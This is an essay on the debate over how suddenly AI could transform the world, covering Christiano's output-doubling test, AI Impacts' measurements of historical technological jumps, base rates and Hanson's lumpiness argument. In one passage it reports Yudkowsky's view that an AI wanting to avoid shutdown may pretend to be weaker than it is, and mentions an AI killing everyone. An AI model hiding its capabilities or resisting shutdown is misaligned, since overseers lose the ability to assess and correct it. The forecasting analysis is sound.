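# The calibration argument against a sudden technological takeoff, and whether a technology can be incommensurable with the rest of the economy

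## The argument and the terms it uses

Forecasters who expect a new technology to transform the world disagree about how abruptly it would do so. Some expect the whole economy to speed up as many firms improve the technology in parallel and earn money from even its early, mediocre versions. World output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would come to double in perhaps four years and later in one, and anyone who reads economic statistics would see the change coming. Others expect the statistics to look ordinary until one project gets something to work that nobody else has, and within days or months is so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter. The technology in dispute is usually artificial intelligence (AI), though most of the evidence comes from older inventions such as ships, aircraft and explosives.

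One argument for gradual progress is that comparable fields have mostly advanced in small steps, so a sudden leap in this one is improbable. It can be called the calibration argument, because people who accept it base their expectations on a track record. The usual reply is that a new kind of capability need not follow the record of the old ones. The most ambitious version of this reply holds that such a capability is incommensurable with the rest of the economy, meaning that the two can't be compared. "Calibration" and "incommensurable" are convenient labels for positions that several people hold in different words.

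### How the dispute arose

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly AI would take off, before thousands of blog readers. Scott Alexander, who was one of those readers, recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on each other over decades or centuries and no single decisive moment. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to vastly superhuman in somewhere between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

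Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace led the research group AI Impacts in collecting cases of sudden progress in older technologies. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their makers intend, took over the gradualist side in February 2018 with his essay "Takeoff Speeds". The forum index *AI takeoff* dates Grace's "Will AI See Sudden Progress?" one day after Christiano's post, and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, posted quick comments from the other side within the week. A fuller reply came in late 2021, when Christiano, Yudkowsky, Bensinger, the AI researcher Rohin Shah and several others argued on a chat server and published the transcripts.

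### Takeoff, and a test for its speed

Takeoff is the period in which a technology goes from having modest effects to transforming the world. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for when this has happened are generally ambiguous. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration. Slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones last months or years, and fast ones last minutes to days.

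Christiano's 2018 essay defines a slow takeoff by the order of doublings in world output instead of by elapsed time. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling. A 25-year doubling corresponds to growth of a little under 3% a year, a four-year doubling to about 19%, and a one-year doubling to 100%. A takeoff is therefore slow if the world spends a few years growing at roughly 19% a year before growth reaches 100%.

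The term "slow takeoff" is misleading, as a simple model from a commenter on the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a single year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as much, raising the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was about one eighty-first of human output, and the total was just above one unit. With a little ordinary human growth, the rise to two units is a complete doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, because output doubled over four years before it doubled in one, even though AI went from a negligible share of world output to three quarters in five years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first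 one-year doubling would begin earlier, when AI output was only half of human output. The total would have grown by only about half in the preceding four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

A second complication is that the test tracks output, which can lag far behind what a technology can do. Alexander reports Yudkowsky's view that regulators may keep working self-driving cars off the roads for years, and that an AI that wants to avoid being switched off may pretend to be weaker than it is. In either case, the growth rate stays flat while capability rises. Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that he expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. That world would fail Christiano's test even if the underlying technology had improved without any jumps. Conversely, a real jump in capability could still pass the test, because slow adoption by firms could produce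 a four-year doubling first.

Christiano at one point described his threshold as roughly beyond any plausible historical precedent. This was too strong, because AI Impacts had looked for past doublings that were not preceded by a doubling over a period four times as long, and had found two in one data series. Both fell between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. When a commenter raised this, Christiano agreed he had been wrong, though he suspected that later revisions of the figures would make those accelerations less sharp. The figures rest on little evidence, since for so early a period the series amounts to population estimates multiplied by an output per head that its compilers assume hardly changed.

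### Discontinuities and base rates

A discontinuity is progress far above what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts measures its size by how many years of progress at the old rate arrived at once. For example, the speed at which an army could send a weapon across the Atlantic rose with the speed of ships and then of aircraft, until the intercontinental ballistic missile. In *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, AI Impacts estimates that the missile brought around 500 years of progress at the earlier rate in one step, and at least 100. The quantity being tracked, here transatlantic speed, is called the metric. Discontinuities are specific to a metric, so an invention that causes an enormous jump in one may be invisible in another.

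Forecasting from such cases requires a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster considers relevantly similar to the present one. The base rate is the fraction of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If four out of forty technologies jumped, the base rate is 10%.

The historical record doesn't settle which cases belong in the reference class, and people on both sides know it. They have long jokingly called the resulting dispute "reference class tennis". In Alexander's account, Christiano likes to compare AI with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess programs, computers, ships and world output as a whole, most of which changed gradually. Yudkowsky compares it with nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin, the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors, and two AI systems that beat earlier programs by a wide margin, AlphaGo (for the board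 game Go) and AlphaFold (for the shapes of proteins). Each list roughly supports the view its author already held, and Alexander complains that there are so many things to compare AI with that anyone can get the result they want.

### The argument and how much it claims

With these terms the argument is short.

1. Comparable fields have advanced mostly in small steps.
2. The field at issue resembles them in the relevant ways.
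3. So a large jump in this field is improbable.

The claim about small steps can be checked, within the limits of the data and the choice of metric. The claim of resemblance is harder to check, and most of the disagreement is about it. Bensinger rejects it outright. He argues that how much a first prototype can do depends on how that particular technology works, so the modest performance of the first steam engines cannot be used to predict what the first atomic bomb could do.

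Christiano bases the resemblance on a mechanism as well as the historical record. A slightly worse version of a useful thing is usually easier to build, so where many people are trying, somebody builds the worse version first. That would explain why the old fields moved in small steps, and it would apply to any new field that attracts enough money and effort. *Foom and Doom 1*, a later defence of sudden takeoff, argues that the smooth view must also identify something that holds progress back and is slow to remove. This obstacle would have to leave systems good enough to look impressive but short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiment. Its author says he cannot see what it would be.

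The word "improbable" can mean two different things here. The strong conclusion is that history rules a jump out. The weak one is that a jump starts with a low probability, which evidence about the particular technology can raise. If the starting probability is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as likely if a jump is coming as if it is not would raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Evidence that is ten times as likely would raise them to 10 to 9, or about 53%. Under the strong conclusion, the starting probability is zero, and no such evidence can raise it.

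Christiano, the leading gradualist of the later debate, holds only the weak conclusion. When a critic in a 2021 comment thread asked why his model seemed so confident, he answered that he put about 30% on a fast takeoff, meaning a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and perhaps 10 to 20% on the wilder kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. Alexander also reports his estimate as about one in three. Christiano added that he gives similar odds to other strange outcomes, such as there never being a technological explosion, and that he did not see how to be less confident in his model without giving those outcomes too little probability. Even a gradualist who puts 30% on a fast takeoff has good reason to prepare for one.

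Shah gave a lower figure than Christiano. He thought the historical evidence, adjusted for what people know about AI, might support a probability near 5% for a discontinuity, before allowing for the chance that the whole way of reasoning is mistaken. That is still the weak form of the conclusion. Shah was estimating the chance of a jump in an AI metric and Christiano the chance of a missing four-year doubling. Either can occur without the other, so the six-fold gap between their figures doesn't measure how much they disagree. Hanson's 2008 picture, with its decades or centuries, sounds most like the strong conclusion, but it describes what he expected to happen, which he could expect without thinking the alternative impossible.

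The strong form therefore has few defenders, perhaps none among the people named here. Replies that cite the Wright brothers or the atomic bomb show that jumps happen. This refutes the strong form but doesn't count against the weak form, because a base rate of 10% already includes such exceptions.

Yudkowsky has a further complaint that does apply to the weak form. He thinks gradualists treat smoothness as a neutral starting point, when it is a specific prediction about how investment turns into capability and capability into economic effect. Bensinger spelled out what a four-year doubling would require. Someone must build AI strong enough to double world output, and do so well before anyone builds something overwhelmingly powerful. Businesses must find a wide range of uses for it, and regulators must allow them. Each condition lowers the probability of such a doubling. Daniel Kokotajlo,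 an AI forecaster, cited these reasons when he put a fast takeoff at about 85% on Christiano's own test. The gap between 30% and 85% comes mostly from a disagreement about which outcome needs a special explanation, and has little to do with whether ships and chess programs improved gradually.

One weakness of Bensinger's list is that its items are not independent. If AI arrives slowly enough for businesses to find many uses for it, regulators also have more time to give way, so multiplying the probabilities of the conditions as if they were independent would make the combined probability too low. The list still shows that "gradual" is a substantive claim that could turn out false in several ways.

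### Three senses of "incommensurable"

People who say that a technology lies beyond comparison may mean any of three things.

People who call a technology incommensurable may mean that it shares no metric with its predecessors. The first X-ray photograph of a living hand, taken in 1895, was a new kind of picture for physicians, so there was no earlier trend for it to exceed.

People who call a technology incommensurable with the rest of the economy may mean that it has no finite price in other goods. In 1800, for example, no amount of grain or gold would have bought a course of penicillin.

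Or they may mean that the rest of the economy does not limit the technology's growth. For example, a factory that made more of its own machines from ore and sunlight, and bought nothing from outside, could keep expanding even if no other industry grew.

A technology can be incommensurable in one of these senses and ordinary in the others. No amount of money could buy penicillin in 1800, but we can compare it with older treatments by counting how many patients survive. X-ray photographs were new in kind, but X-ray machines soon had a price, and their makers depended on other industries for glass, copper and electricity.

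The senses of "incommensurable" also weaken the calibration argument in different ways. If a technology shares no metric with the past, forecasters can't use the record of past steps to predict it, but that isn't evidence that a jump is likely. If it has no finite price, world output may be a poor measure of its arrival, and Christiano's test could miss the event it is meant to detect. Growth that doesn't depend on the rest of the economy looks like the most direct route to a takeoff, but it need not be sudden. A self-copying factory that took thirty years to double would eventually outgrow a world economy that grew more slowly, without ever making a jump.

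## How the size of a technological jump is measured

Anyone who claims that comparable fields have advanced mostly in small steps needs a way to measure a step. AI Impacts measures a step by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, which puts ships, explosives and telegraphs on one scale. But the number of years depends on several choices, and some inventions have no such number.

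### From a new record to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019. A researcher starts with a development that somebody thinks was abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton. The researcher then picks one of many possible metrics, such as how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, the number of gins in use, or the number of workers they injure. In practice, researchers often choose whichever metric has historical data.

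The researcher then lists the record values by date and works out, for each new record, how fast the metric had been rising beforehand. This past rate is the average rise between the previous record and some earlier one, which need not be the first in the series. If a trend was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, the researcher may count only the years since 1967. The size of the jump follows from a short formula:

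years ahead of trend = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate − years elapsed

Suppose the last record, five years ago, was 600 units, and the metric had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the device is 95 years ahead of the trend.

Subtracting the elapsed years makes a large difference when a field has stagnated. If the metric had stayed at 600 units for a century before the new device raised it to 800, the gain would still equal 100 years of progress, but 100 years would have passed, so the jump would be zero and the sudden gain would not count as a discontinuity.

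Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage instead of a constant amount. For those the researcher compares ratios:

years ahead of trend = log(new value ÷ last value) ÷ log(1 + yearly growth rate) − years elapsed

In the example, 2 units a year on a base of 600 is growth of a third of one percent. At that percentage rate, growing from 600 to 800 would take about 86 years, so the jump shrinks from 95 years to 81. The difference is small here because the gain is only a third of the starting value, but it can be enormous when the gain is larger.

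AI Impacts expects every trend to be either linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. It judges the fit by eye and doesn't usually search for a better curve. One jump doesn't change its expectations much. It concludes that a faster trend has begun only after two fast steps in a row.

### Cut-offs, and what "robust" adds

AI Impacts reports a jump only if it equals at least 10 years of earlier progress. It calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large.

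These cut-offs require improvements of very different sizes in different fields, because the unit is a year of the field's own past progress. The Royal Navy's *Britannia* of 1762 was about 3% larger than the record warship of six years earlier, which was enough to count as a ten-year jump. In a field where performance doubles every year, ten years of progress is a factor of about 1,000. A sudden hundredfold improvement there would equal less than seven years of progress, so AI Impacts would not report it.

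Very slow earlier progress has the opposite effect and produces very large numbers. For more than four thousand years after the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything more than a fifth taller than the tallest of them, so the Eiffel Tower of 1889 was about 10,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also compares the tower with only the tallest freestanding structures still standing at each date, which puts it 54 years ahead.

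A jump is called "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier values formed a clear trend and that the new one clearly broke it. Where the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new record far from the best-guess curve isn't very surprising, because the guess was poor. A large jump is therefore not necessarily robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts the Eiffel Tower's 54-year jump as robust but not its 10,000-year one.

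These are one researcher's judgements, and much of the underlying data comes from Wikipedia. Grace says she wouldn't be surprised if closer work changed one or two entries on her list of large robust jumps, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no trend for the world's largest ships to measure this jump against, so it used the trend for the Royal Navy's biggest battleships instead. This is reasonable because the world's largest ship three years before the *Great Eastern* was only slightly bigger than the largest of these warships, so the overall trend can't have been much steeper than the Navy's.

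The *Great Eastern* was 22,990 tons by an old British measure of cargo capacity, compared with 3,759 for the record warship of 1852. This puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of an exponential trend. By displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, it was 407 years ahead.

Even with an exponential trend, the size of the jump in years depends on where the trend starts. A sixfold gain equal to more than 400 years of progress implies past growth of about 0.4% a year. Between 1804 and 1852, however, the record warships grew by about 0.8% a year. At that rate, the same ship would be only about 210 years ahead of the trend.

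The choice between an exponential and a hyperbola matters far more. An exponential grows by the same percentage every year. On a hyperbola the percentage itself keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of the warships' tonnage fell in nearly a straight line over time, which corresponds to

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. The straight line reaches zero in about 1869, and at that point the predicted tonnage is infinite. On this curve, shipbuilders were due to produce a ship of any size whatever by 1869, so a ship of 1858 could be at most 11 years early. The *Great Eastern* comes out 11 years ahead by tonnage and 13 by displacement, for which the curve runs to infinity slightly later.

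The ship's eleven-year lead over the trend was the largest possible under the hyperbola, though it sounds modest. A ship ten times bigger would not have had a larger lead.

There are arguments for both curves. The hyperbola fitted the warships well up to the 1860s, and measured against it, none of their eleven apparent jumps in tonnage reaches ten years of progress. But it failed almost at once as a forecast, since no ship longer than the *Great Eastern* appeared until 1899. AI Impacts knew that only in hindsight, but it could have favored an exponential without hindsight, because exponential growth is much more common in technology. Probably warships were growing faster and faster, so 400 years is too high, and the *Great Eastern* was still very different from anything shipbuilders had been doing. Grace says she is unsure what to make of it. The ship ran at a loss for years and never filled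 its holds, which suggests that other shipbuilders had good reasons not to build one like it.

Another way to measure a jump is to count the years until others catch up, which requires no extrapolation. Nuño Sempere used this method in an independent investigation, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, and measured the jump at 41 years, the time until a longer ship appeared. His figure is much lower than 400 years mainly because ships grew much faster after 1858 than before. The drawback for forecasters is that nobody could have calculated it in 1858.

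The choice of curve also mattered when Sempere looked at record times for travelling round the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the travel time. Halvings make more sense here, because a trend that removes the same number of hours every year eventually predicts journeys that take negative time.

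### The telegraph and the choice of metric

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message between New York and London was by ship, which took about nine days. In August of that year, a telegraph cable under the Atlantic began to work. It took about 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message from Queen Victoria. At that pace, 140 characters would take perhaps four hours. The cable failed within weeks, and a lasting one did not enter service until 1866.

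AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the first cable 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend and counts its replacement as another jump of 1,335 years. Both figures are for a 140-character message, a length the researchers say they chose somewhat arbitrarily. Grace points out that in 1858 a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The size of the jump therefore depends on the length of the message, and the cable was no improvement for a long report that was already written.

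The choice of the Atlantic matters as much as the choice of message length. Telegraphs and chains of signalling towers were already working on land, but a record of ocean crossings excludes them. All the progress people had made with them therefore entered the record at once, when a cable crossed the ocean. AI Impacts expected such a narrow metric to make a jump more likely.

The result is different for a broader metric, the bandwidth-distance product, which engineers often use to rate communication lines. It multiplies the amount of data a line carries per second by the distance it can carry them. *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports no jump of more than ten years in this metric between 1840 and 2015. The two results can both be true because the 1858 cable changed what people could do across one ocean, while the general capacity to move information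 over distance grew without a comparable break.

The smooth result also depends on the choice of curve. If the past trend is modelled as ordinary exponential growth, the arrival of optical fibre is a 27-year jump. The jump disappears only if the logarithm of the product is modelled as growing exponentially, so that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. AI Impacts prefers that curve because it fits better. The data also leave out many small improvements. The best electrical cables at the time were probably within a factor of two of the first optical fibres, a gap of about six years at the growth rate of the time. That makes the 27-year figure doubtful even if the past trend was an ordinary exponential. Since January 2023 the page has carried a warning that it contains uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts thinks they probably don't affect the conclusion.

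Anyone looking for a jump can always invent a metric that shows one. AI Impacts gives the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street from one grocery store, which jumped when her household discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer. Its researchers ignored such metrics. But there is no sharp line between seltzer deliveries to one street and short messages sent across one ocean, so researchers have to decide which narrow metrics people have reason to care about.

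### Inventions with nothing before them

The formula requires a past rate, which takes at least two earlier values to calculate. The first two entries in any series therefore can't count as jumps, however large the advances were. This is a serious limitation when the series begins with the invention that people want to know about.

Airspeed is the clearest case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) covers piloted, powered aircraft from 1903, the year of the Wright brothers' first flight, to 1976. The only jump worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, reached 1,132 mph. It beat a year-old record by about 310 mph (the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2* puts the margin at over 300 mph). Records had been rising by 16 mph a year, so this was a jump of 19 years. The invention of the aeroplane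 doesn't count as a jump, because the list includes only aeroplane speeds and the first aeroplane had no earlier record to beat.

A broader metric can supply the missing earlier data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) tracks the greatest height that any object reached by human means, whether or not anyone was on board. Early entries include thrown stones, kites, and debris from a gunpowder explosion in 1280 that AI Impacts estimates rose about 2.5 kilometres. A balloon that reached 4,000 metres in 1784 was 1,032 years ahead of the trend in this metric, and one that reached 7,280 metres in 1803 was 1,693 years ahead.

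The 1,032-year jump came in 1784, the year after the first balloon flights with people on board. Those flights began at 24 metres, far below the medieval debris, and by December 1783 balloons had reached 2,700 metres, only a little above it. The 1784 jump added another 1,300 metres. This equalled about a thousand years of progress only because the earlier record, on the researchers' rough estimates, had been rising by little more than a metre a year. They note that the jump would still be large if the true rate were ten times higher. By the formula, it would then be about 100 years, which only just qualifies. Neither balloon jump is on Grace's list of robust ones.

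A small change in the definition removes even these. The altitude series measures height from the launch site, so climbing a mountain doesn't count, and the balloon flight of 1803 is a 1,693-year jump. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), Jeffrey Heninger counted people instead of objects and measured from sea level. By that definition, the record before 1800 belongs to Inca climbers, who left three mummies on a summit 6,739 metres high around 1500. The 1803 balloon went only about 540 metres higher. Heninger gave no size for this jump because nobody knows how the climbers' own record had developed.

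### What a finding of "no discontinuity" asserts

When AI Impacts reports no discontinuity, it means that in one metric, over the years with usable data, no new record was more than ten years ahead of the curve a researcher had drawn through the earlier records. This finding is useful but easy to overinterpret.

Progress can speed up sharply without producing a large jump by this measure. AI Impacts (2019) found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it treated them as a single linear trend. Yet around the time of the first jet-propelled vehicles, the record's average rise increased from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year. The new records came so close together that none was far ahead of the average up to that point. When AI Impacts split the series into several trends, it found four jumps of between 12 and 25 years. Either way, a forecaster relying on the old rate would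 soon have been badly wrong. For many purposes, a ninetyfold increase in the rate matters more than whether any single record came ten years early.

An invention can be important, or a large jump by another measure, even if it caused no discontinuity in the measure being studied. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier drug already worked. As far as Grace could tell, penicillin's main advantage over that drug was that it was much less terrible to take, which death counts capture poorly. Nuclear weapons were a very large jump in energy per kilogram of explosive, but not clearly in energy per dollar.

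The airspeed series is therefore weak evidence that aviation arrived gradually. It does support the narrower claim that once people had aeroplanes, they made them faster for half a century without any single step worth more than ten years of progress. A gradualist who applies it to a technology that doesn't exist yet must explain why progress after an invention is a good guide to the size of the jump made by the invention itself.

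## What other fields suggest about the odds of a jump

The simplest way to estimate the odds of a jump from the history of other technologies is to count how many of them jumped. Robin Hanson prefers to ask whether progress in most fields comes in a few large pieces or many small ones, and whether AI research looks any different. Both approaches make a sudden leap look unlikely, but how unlikely depends on choices the historical record doesn't settle.

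### AI Impacts' 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twelve of them, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump, meaning a clear break equal to at least a century of earlier progress. Ten events produced all 14 of these jumps, because one event can break records in several metrics. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a jump equal to more than a century of earlier progress in both passenger travel and weapons delivery. Including smaller and less clear jumps, 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump, for a total of 88.

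These totals come from the latest substantial update, of April 2020. The count was lower when the work was less advanced. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions only about five verified jumps of more than ten years. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of what people can.)

The 32% figure is too high for technology in general because the researchers looked for cases that somebody suspected of being abrupt. They call it a loose upper bound, and nobody knows how loose. For some purposes, though, it could be too low. The researchers followed some trends for only a short part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. Any technology also has many metrics, so it is more likely to jump in at least one of them than in any particular one.

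The kind of metric made a large difference. AI Impacts classed 16 of the trends as features of products, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, which people value but which are not the product's whole purpose. Eleven of those 16 had a large jump, robust or not. Six other trends tracked something closer to what a product is for, and none of them had a large jump. This gives gradualists some support, since a leap in what people want from a technology matters more than a leap in one of its features. But six trends is a very small sample. If the true chance of a large jump were as high as 39%, all six would still lack one about one time in twenty.

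### From a count to a probability

The same jumps yield very different frequencies, depending on what one divides them by. These are AI Impacts' figures for large robust jumps.

| What one measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one such jump | 32% |
| Such jumps per trend per year | about 0.1% |
| New records that were such jumps | 1.4% |
| Progress that came from such jumps | 14% |

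At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one jump in a given metric over ten years is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. This is the figure that most favours the gradualists, but it applies to only one metric. A commenter in a later discussion pointed out that a jump in any strategically important metric would matter. If there were ten such metrics and they jumped independently, the chance of at least one jump in the decade would be nearly 10%.

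The yearly rate also depends on how one averages. Suppose one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has one in 4,000. Their rates are 1% and 0.025% a year, which average to about 0.5%. Pooling the years instead gives two jumps in 4,100 years, or about 0.05% a year. AI Impacts averaged the rates of its trends to get 0.1%. Its pooled rate is about 0.02%, but it warns that thousands of early years with poor data strongly affect that figure.

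Counting by records gives a much higher answer. In a field that sets one record a year, a 1.4% chance per record comes to about 13% over ten years. In a field that sets one every month, the figure would be far higher. That is hard to believe, because a record set a month after the last one is usually a smaller advance than one that took thirty years. Counting by calendar time has the opposite fault, because a year in which thousands of engineers worked on a problem counts the same as a year in which nobody did.

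A perfect record of gradual progress would not rule out a jump either. Suppose AI Impacts had studied 38 independent trends and found no jumps. The usual 95% upper bound on the chance of a jump per trend would be 7.6%, because at that rate 38 trends would still show no jumps 5% of the time (0.924^38 is about 0.05). Getting that bound below 1% would take about 300 independent trends with no jumps. The real trends aren't independent, since several often describe the same area. If one counted only the 21 areas, finding no jumps would leave an upper bound of about 13%.

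### Sempere's fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. The list includes aviation, aluminium, condoms and roller coasters. He read briefly about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the plausible jumps as big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

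This sample is much closer to random than AI Impacts', but the measurements are much rougher. Sempere did not calculate how many years ahead of trend each invention was, and he suspected that his own interest in jumps led him to see too many. He guessed that about a third of the 12 he rated as big would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four out of 50, or 8%. This guess can be partly checked because AI Impacts had already investigated seven of the 12 and found jumps in three, all large and robust. The same proportion of all 12 would be about five. Sempere also thought the stricter test might be too strict, since it excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor data.

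His yearly rates depend heavily on the starting date. Measured from the first mention of each technology, the first big jump took an average of 1,055 years, which suggests a rate of about 0.1% a year. But people had dreamed of flying, and used petroleum, for a very long time before much happened. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the average fell to 88 years, or about 1% a year. Both averages cover only technologies that did jump. He estimates that about 10% of technologies ever have a large robust jump, which lowers the second rate to roughly 0.1% a year across all technologies.

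For AI, Sempere raised these figures to a 30% chance that it is the kind of technology that ever has a large robust jump and, if it is, a 2% chance of one each year. Together, these give a 5% to 6% chance of a jump over ten years. He said he had no principled method for the adjustment and drew on his experience as a forecaster.

Rohin Shah went through the 12 big cases, warning that he knew very little about most of them. He accepted printing, thought rockets and aluminium probably belonged on the list, and agreed that nuclear weapons and spaceflight were jumps from nothing to something, though both took a huge amount of effort. He doubted the other seven or didn't think they counted against gradual progress in AI. Petroleum use may have shot up, for instance, but that happens whenever a better technology replaces a worse one, and few people had been trying to maximise petroleum use. Shah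 thought the test should be whether people suddenly became much better at heating their homes or travelling long distances.

The cases Shah rejected included the transistor, which Sempere had listed as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern integrated circuits possible. Shah replied that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they eventually replaced, and that most of the benefit came only after decades of further work. Another commenter pointed to data from the economist William Nordhaus showing that the number of computations a dollar could buy grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Sempere answered that MOSFETs were much better for making circuits small, even if they were worse in other ways at first. The two sides largely agree on the history but disagree about which metric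 counts.

Printing is harder to classify. Sempere and Shah both count it as a jump, but AI Impacts does not class the fall in book prices after Gutenberg as a large, robust jump. Although prices dropped steeply, the earlier trend was too unclear to tell how far ahead of it they were. AI Impacts does find jumps in the number of books produced after the press, equivalent to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

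Shah thinks printing could jump because so few people had been trying to improve book production. European scribes produced about 50,000 manuscripts a year, using perhaps 25,000 person-years of labour, and presumably far less effort went into finding a better method. Sempere had first suggested that European printers inherited a technique from China, where it had to handle thousands of characters, and found it far more efficient for an alphabet. A commenter objected that European printing almost certainly developed independently. Gutenberg's method of casting large quantities of type from a mould had no Chinese precedent, and Europe already had cheap paper from water-powered mills. Sempere then marked his explanation as probably wrong.

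### A jump somewhere, or at a named point

Shah had a more basic objection to using the 24%. He thought it was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field will have a big jump at some point in its history, but forecasters who worry about AI are asking about a jump at one particular time, around when AI systems first become about as capable as people. The chance of a jump at that time could be much lower, such as the 5% he had started from, even if the chance over the field's whole history is 24%.

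If a field has a 24% chance of a big jump over a century, and the chance is the same every year, the chance in any given decade is about 2.7%. Anyone who assigns a higher chance to the decade in which AI reaches human level has to explain why a jump is more likely then.

But human level is a level of performance, and a jump passes many levels at once. If a metric rises slowly for 100 years and then gains another century's worth of progress in a single day, that day accounts for half of all the levels it has passed. For a question about a particular level, the 14% in the table is therefore a better guide than the rate of jumps per year. It is roughly the chance that a large robust jump carried the technology past a level picked at random on a typical AI Impacts trend. In trends with at least one such jump, the chance was 38%.

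The 14% comes from trends that already looked abrupt, so the figure for technology in general should be lower, which is easily compatible with Shah's 5%. An estimate of 1% or less is much harder to defend by arguing that jumps are rare in any given year. AI Impacts' page on AGI calls the base rate for jumps "extremely low", which fits the yearly rate better than the share of progress.

### Hanson's lumps

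Hanson asks how lumpy innovation is, meaning how much progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. This doesn't require deciding what counts as a jump. If AI progress is unusually lumpy, one team might make a large innovation and get far ahead of the others. Otherwise, the lead will probably stay small and progress will be spread over many teams. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he distinguishes lumpiness from how many different tasks a single system performs, since one very broad system could still be built from many small innovations.

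Hanson set out the argument in a March 2018 blog post, after Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence for sudden progress. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without records of human games and still surpassed earlier versions of AlphaGo. Hanson replied that one unusually large event shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large such events usually are. We learn little about the overall distribution of earthquakes from one big earthquake, for example, though two big "lumps" of progress in a row would be stronger evidence. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that AlphaGo did look like a lump, but no more so than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

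Lumpiness determines how much warning there is. Hanson's example is a technology that people expect, on average, in 200 years. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, there is a 1-in-200 chance of it each year, and about a 2.5% chance within five years. That might be enough to justify preparing now. The date is much easier to predict if the technology takes many small advances. If it takes 100 discoveries in sequence, each with an average wait of two years, the average total is still 200 years, but the standard deviation is only 20 years, because early and late discoveries mostly cancel out. The chance of finishing within five years of the start is practically zero.

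This helps only if people know roughly how much work remains. If researchers have already made 98 of the 100 discoveries, the technology could easily arrive within five years. Hanson acknowledged that anyone with no idea how close AI was would still have to treat its arrival as nearly random. He relied on experienced AI researchers, who he said pretty uniformly thought they were not close. That was a judgement about AI in 2019 that no study of lumpiness could confirm.

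### What citation counts show

Hanson proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy. Bigger advances should attract more citations, so if machine learning advances in unusually big steps, its citations should be unusually concentrated on a few papers. Hanson said that finding this in recent machine learning research would change his mind, but that he did not expect to find it. In the 2019 interview, he added that he would also be moved by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, and especially by evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

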